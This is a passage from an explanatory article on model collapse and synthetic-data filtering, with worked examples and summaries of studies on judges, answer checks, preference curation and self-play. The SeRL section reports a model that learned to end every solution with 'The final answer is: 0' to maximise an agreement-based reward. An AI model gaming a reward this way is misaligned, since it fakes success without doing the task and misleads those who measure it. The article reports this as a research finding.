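They think neural networks mostly satisfy their conditions, at least approximately. That seems optimistic for large networks, whose parameters can usually be changed in many ways without changing the output. The proof also assumes that some setting of the parameters reproduces the real distribution exactly, which no language model can do for human text. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a generator that favours typical answers from the start, and neither does the Gaussian model.

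A recent experiment suggests that keeping data can also have uneven effects. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* measured average loss, while *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) examines separate skills. The researchers fine-tuned an instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on accumulated synthetic data and tested it on school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They used a statistical method from educational testing to estimate which skills the model had mastered. Skills that were already strong improved, while weak ones got worse.

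## Whether filtering prevents narrowing or speeds it

Almost every developer filters generated data before training on it. Optimists think this stops one model's errors from reaching the next, while pessimists think it is another way of losing the rare examples in the tail of the distribution. A filter can easily introduce a recurring bias of the kind that keeping the human data doesn't correct.

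People who disagree about whether filtering prevents narrowing or speeds it often have different filters in mind. A near-duplicate filter compares each new item with those already accepted and rejects repeats. A correctness check runs a program's tests, verifies a proof, or compares an answer with a known one or with the answer the model gives most often. In a quality judgment, a model or a person scores items or chooses between them.

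### A judge that slightly prefers common items

Suppose a generator writes ten types of item. Five are common and make up 18% of the output each, and five are rare and make up 2% each, so rare items are 10% of the total. A judge passes 90% of the common items and 60% of the rare ones, perhaps because its training data contained few rare items. Out of 1,000 items, 810 common and 60 rare ones pass, so the rare share drops from 10% to 6.9% (60/870).

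If the next model reproduces these shares and the same judge filters its output, the ratio of rare to common items shrinks by the same factor again. With $s_t$ as the rare share after $t$ generations,

$$\frac{s_t}{1-s_t}=\left(\frac{0.6}{0.9}\right)^{t}\frac{s_0}{1-s_0}.$$

After five generations the rare share is 1.4%. This assumes that every model copies the shares in its training data exactly, that the datasets are too large for chance to matter, and that the pass rates never change. It also assumes that the filtered output replaces all earlier data, an assumption the table relaxes.

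| Training data in each generation | Rare share after 1 | After 5 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered output only | 6.9% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| 90% filtered output, 10% human data | 7.2% | 3.2% | 2.5% |
| Half filtered output, half human data | 8.4% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| Original data plus all filtered output so far | 8.4% | 6.2% | 2.5% |

Keeping a fixed share of human data stops the decline at some level. Adding synthetic data to the original data without replacing it only slows the decline, because the original data becomes a smaller and smaller part of the pool.

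A near-duplicate filter usually does the opposite and raises the share of rare items, because common items are more likely to resemble something already in the pool. If it passed 60% of the common items and 90% of the rare ones, the rare share would rise to 14% after one generation and 46% after five. The dataset would become more varied than the human original but also less like it. Such a filter also can't add a type that the generator never writes, and if it compares only wording, as the ROUGE-L filter does, it misses ideas repeated in different words.

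### The case for checking answers

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, argue that generated data often contains good answers that the generator can't pick out. They trained a small model on 200,000 examples to calculate the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices. With greedy decoding, its answer was within 1% of the truth for 20% of the matrices. When it produced 50 candidate answers for each matrix, at least one was that accurate for 60% of the matrices, but the candidate it assigned the highest probability was that accurate for only 19%.

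An outside check can find the good answers, and it doesn't have to be perfect. Feng and colleagues analysed a task with two possible labels. Let $p$ be the generator's error rate, $\phi$ the chance that the filter keeps a correct label and $\psi$ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. With unlimited data, the student becomes perfectly accurate if

$$p<\frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi},$$

and learns the exact opposite of the truth if $p$ is above this value. The condition is equivalent to $(1-p)\phi>p\psi$, which means that correct labels outnumber wrong ones among those the filter keeps. For example, a generator that is wrong 60% of the time can be rescued by a filter that keeps 90% of the correct labels and 45% of the wrong ones, because 36 correct and 27 wrong labels remain out of every 100.

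In the eigenvalue task, a new model trained on 10 million unchecked examples did worse than the generator, while filtering with a perfect check nearly doubled accuracy. The new model did better than the generator even when the filter kept all the correct answers and about half of the wrong ones.

Judging text was harder. Feng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on an eighth of 307,000 news articles with professional summaries, then had it summarise all of them. They kept the eighth of the generated summaries that shared the most words with the human ones. A student trained on these scored higher than one trained on all the human summaries. This selection shows what an ideal filter could do, but it saves no human work because it requires a human summary of every article. Selection by a Llama-3 model did about as well as random selection, even though that model wrote better summaries than the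 Llama-2 model.

Selecting articles by the generator's own confidence did improve on the generator, apparently because it favoured those that were easy to learn from. These were probably typical articles, and a score based on shared words doesn't measure whether unusual stories disappeared.

### How little outside help is enough

*Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025), from Google Research, considers how much outside information a training loop needs. In each generation, the model answers every question $k$ times and a check selects the correct answers. An outside source, such as a person, then answers the questions the model got wrong every time. The next model trains on both sets of answers and everything collected earlier.

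The outside source can be poor. It only has to answer at least a share $\beta$ of any set of questions correctly, and nobody has to know which answers are right. Amin and colleagues prove that the final model's error is very likely to be at most $\varepsilon$ after

$$T\ge\frac{\log(2/\varepsilon)}{\beta}+\frac{2\alpha}{\beta\varepsilon}+1$$

generations, where $\alpha$ is the total weight of each batch of outside answers in training. If 10% of the outside answers are correct, the target error is 5% and $\alpha=\varepsilon$, this takes 58 generations. With 7,000 questions, the proof also requires about 170 answers per question in each generation.

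The idea comes from boosting, an older technique that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one by concentrating on the examples earlier ones got wrong. An ordinary filter discards the questions a model fails, so difficult subjects gradually disappear from the training data, whereas boosting sends those questions back for another attempt. In the ten-type example, a developer could do something similar by generating items until each type regained its original share of the accepted items. This would take about 1.7 attempts per accepted rare item and 1.1 per common one, but the program would have to identify each item's type.

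The theorem assumes that the check on the model's answers is never wrong and that the model perfectly learns every question in the data, even those that rarely appear. The second assumption removes much of the difficulty with rare material. Even so, the method worked in practice with the small model Gemma 2 2B. The table shows results after five generations on school mathematics and programming.

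| Training data | Maths test, one try | Maths training problems, 8 tries | Programming training problems, one try | Same, 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.9% | 62.6% | 22.7% | 69.8% |
| All generated answers | 15.3% | 39.3% | 22.7% | 39.6% |
| Correct answers only | 37.1% | 72.8% | 62.6% | 69.0% |
| Correct answers plus outside answers | 44.6% | 84.3% | 69.0% | 84.0% |

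Filtering alone prevented the decline. But in programming, it almost tripled the model's success rate on the first try without increasing the number of problems it could solve in 32 tries. Filtering evidently made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. Outside answers let it solve more of the training problems, though scores on the programming test hardly differed (32.8% against 32.0%).

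The "outside source" in these experiments was the original Gemma model, with a fixed number of attempts and an answer key to pick out its correct answers. The outside information therefore came from the key. People wrote all the questions, which stayed the same throughout, so the range of subjects couldn't narrow. The results are good evidence that checking answers prevents a loss of accuracy, but they don't show what happens when a model also writes the questions.

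### Training on what people prefer

No answer key exists for a poem or a picture, so the filter has to be someone's judgment. Midjourney, an image service, shows users four pictures for each request, and the public dataset JourneyDB collected the ones they chose to enlarge. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied what happens when each new model trains on such choices. If users pick from many candidates and choose item $x$ with a probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, then

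$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}.$$

The judge example follows the same rule, with pass rates in place of $e^{r}$. After $t$ generations, filtering has multiplied the original probability of $x$ by a factor proportional to $e^{t\,r(x)}$. This matches the formula for preference training with $\beta=1/t$, so each generation has the same effect as weakening the penalty for moving away from the original model.

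Ferbach and colleagues prove that the output converges to only the items with the highest reward, which keep their relative proportions. If each generation also includes a fixed share of real data, the distance from the real distribution stays bounded, but the preferred items remain too common.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) describes an experiment in which an image generator retrained on curated pictures produced more and more aeroplanes, the class with the highest preference score. Adding real pictures brought the output closer to the real distribution, but a limited amount was not enough when some of the curation was malicious.

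These results assume that people's tastes stay the same. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let tastes move towards whatever the model produces. With curated output alone, an item with a large enough early advantage takes over completely, and people's preferences settle on it too. With enough reference data, the system ends at the same mixture wherever it starts. This guarantee may require a lot of reference data, because their bound on how much curation can magnify a small difference is enough by itself only if curated output makes up less than a sixth of the training data. A stable mixture may well be possible with much more curated output.

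### Selection against an incomplete reference

A filter can narrow a dataset even when it isn't based on anyone's taste. A hospital that checks synthetic records against its own patients' records will tend to reject accurate records of conditions it has never treated. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, prove that such selection can remove the protection against collapse that accumulating data otherwise provides.

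They start from a Gaussian refitted to accumulating data, which keeps nearly all its variance when there is no filter. They then add a filter that keeps only the share $\alpha$ of new examples closest to a fixed target. The mean moves to the target and the variance falls to zero, at least as fast as a constant multiple of

$$t^{-\psi},$$

where $\psi$ here is a positive number that depends on how strongly the filter shrinks each batch.

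Even a mild filter narrows the pool considerably in this model. Suppose the target is the true centre, the batches are very large, and the filter removes only the 10% of examples farthest from the centre. The kept examples have 62% of the variance of the full batch. The variance of the pool falls to about 45% of its original value after ten generations and 20% after a hundred, even though the pool still contains all the original data.

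Simulations with other distributions, including some with several groups or long tails, had similar results. After 200 generations of accumulation, the data kept 95% to 104% of its original spread without selection and 1.5% to 14% with it. Increasing the batch size from 100 to 500 didn't help, because larger batches reduce chance errors but not systematic ones.

The filter in the theorem is harsher than filtering with an incomplete reference set usually is. It selects towards a single point, and variance vanishes even if that point is the exact centre of the real data. A filter that accepts anything close to any of 175 varied seeds would not reduce the data to one point, though it would still exclude subjects far from all of them.

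Qiao and colleagues also tested filters on images, dividing the real pictures among ten parties. When each party's pictures were representative, the filters did better than random selection. When each party's pictures were skewed, three standard filters gave lower recall than random selection on the CIFAR-10 photographs (0.35 to 0.47, compared with 0.48) but higher recall on photographs of faces. The training pool contained no real pictures, so these experiments don't show how much keeping them would have helped.

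The small text experiment by Qiao and colleagues and the one by Feng and colleagues both used Llama-2-7B, the same news collection and a word-overlap score, but this kind of score helped or harmed the student depending on what the reference covered. Feng and colleagues compared each summary with the human summary of the same article, and the student improved. Qiao and colleagues used only technology news as the reference, and the student did worse on other topics than one trained on randomly selected summaries. The damage appeared early and persisted.

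### Models that write their own training questions

Self-play systems test this directly, because the model writes questions, a filter selects among them, and the model trains on those it keeps before writing more. *SeRL* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) started with 500 competition mathematics problems and two instruction-tuned models, a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen. Its prompts resembled those in *Self-Instruct* but reversed the ratio, with two seed problems and six generated ones in each.

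The filter applied the same ROUGE-L limit as *Self-Instruct* and removed very long or short problems. The model then answered each remaining problem 16 times. Fang and colleagues kept a problem only if the most common answer appeared in 20% to 80% of the attempts, and rewarded the model for giving that answer. Each iteration covered 7,500 generated problems.

Accuracy on the MATH-500 test set rose and then levelled off. The Llama model went from 47.6% to 52.6% in three iterations and was at 52.0% after six. The Qwen model rose from 74.2% to 76.1%. Both models did better starting from 500 seeds than when trained on 7,500 human-written problems with known answers, which gave 49.7% and 74.8% respectively.

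Without the difficulty limits, the Llama model's accuracy fell to 11.6% because it learned to end its solutions with "The final answer is: 0". If all 16 attempts end this way, they agree perfectly and earn the full reward. Agreement is a weak substitute for a correctness check because the model can increase it without solving anything. Even with the limits, the accuracy of the most common of 16 answers didn't keep rising. Training mostly taught the models to give on the first try an answer they could already reach by voting.

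Whether the problems became less varied is uncertain, because Fang and colleagues analysed diversity only in the first iteration. In that iteration, most generated problems shared little wording with the seeds, and a plot of their embeddings looked about as spread out as the human problems. However, the problem lengths suggest some narrowing. The standard deviation of length was 106 tokens for the seeds and 27 to 36 for the generated problems, with no steady decline over three iterations. The length filter probably explains part of the difference.

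R-Zero, a later system in which one model writes questions and another solves them, showed clearer signs of narrowing. Its developers penalised questions that shared wording with others in the same batch. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that this penalty fell over successive iterations, as intended, while repetition rose both within and between them. The penalty can miss repetition because two problems, such as one about chickens and rabbits and one about cars and wheels, can use different words but have the same solution. After three iterations, accuracy typically stopped rising or fell back towards that of the untrained model.

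Li, He and colleagues changed how the filter compares questions. A coding model turns each question into a short program with neutral variable names, and the filter compares these programs with those from all earlier iterations. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 42.6% on seven mathematics tests before training and 49.1% with R-Zero. With the new method, it averaged 50.7% after three iterations and 52.6% after five. The method also mixes earlier questions back into the training data, so the better filter may not account for all of the improvement.

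Other systems use outside information. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single model proposes and solves programming tasks, and the system checks the answers by running the code. This prevents the trick of always answering 0, but a correct program can still repeat an old idea. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) describes SPICE, which gets its variety from documents by basing each question on a retrieved passage. It also describes Evol-RL, whose developers found that the solutions became less varied.

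### The seed set as a filter's reference

A small seed set misses many rare subjects, so it is risky to reject items based on it. If a developer draws 175 seeds at random from the ten-type distribution, each rare type will have three or four seeds on average, but there is a 14% chance that at least one of the five rare types will have none. A filter that keeps only items close to a seed could then remove that type entirely.

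Seeds are safer as a minimum requirement. A program can check that every seed has some accepted items close to it and request new items where there are none. This protects the subjects that the seeds cover without penalising others, but it can't protect a subject that no seed mentions.

Human examples can also test the filter. If a judge passes 90% of human-written items of one type and 60% of another, its bias is visible before training begins. Three or four examples of each type are too few, because a judge with a 60% pass rate has a 22% chance of passing three out of three. With 30 examples of each type, the judge would pass 27 of one and 18 of the other on average, a difference that is much easier to detect. The extra examples have to be of the rare types, so someone must first identify those types.

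Combining several sources can produce a wider reference. In Qiao and colleagues' image experiments, the ten parties built a shared reference from their skewed collections without exchanging the pictures. On CIFAR-10, selecting against this reference gave a recall of 0.57, compared with 0.48 for random selection. For text, the equivalent would be seeds from several groups with different interests, instead of 175 tasks from one laboratory.
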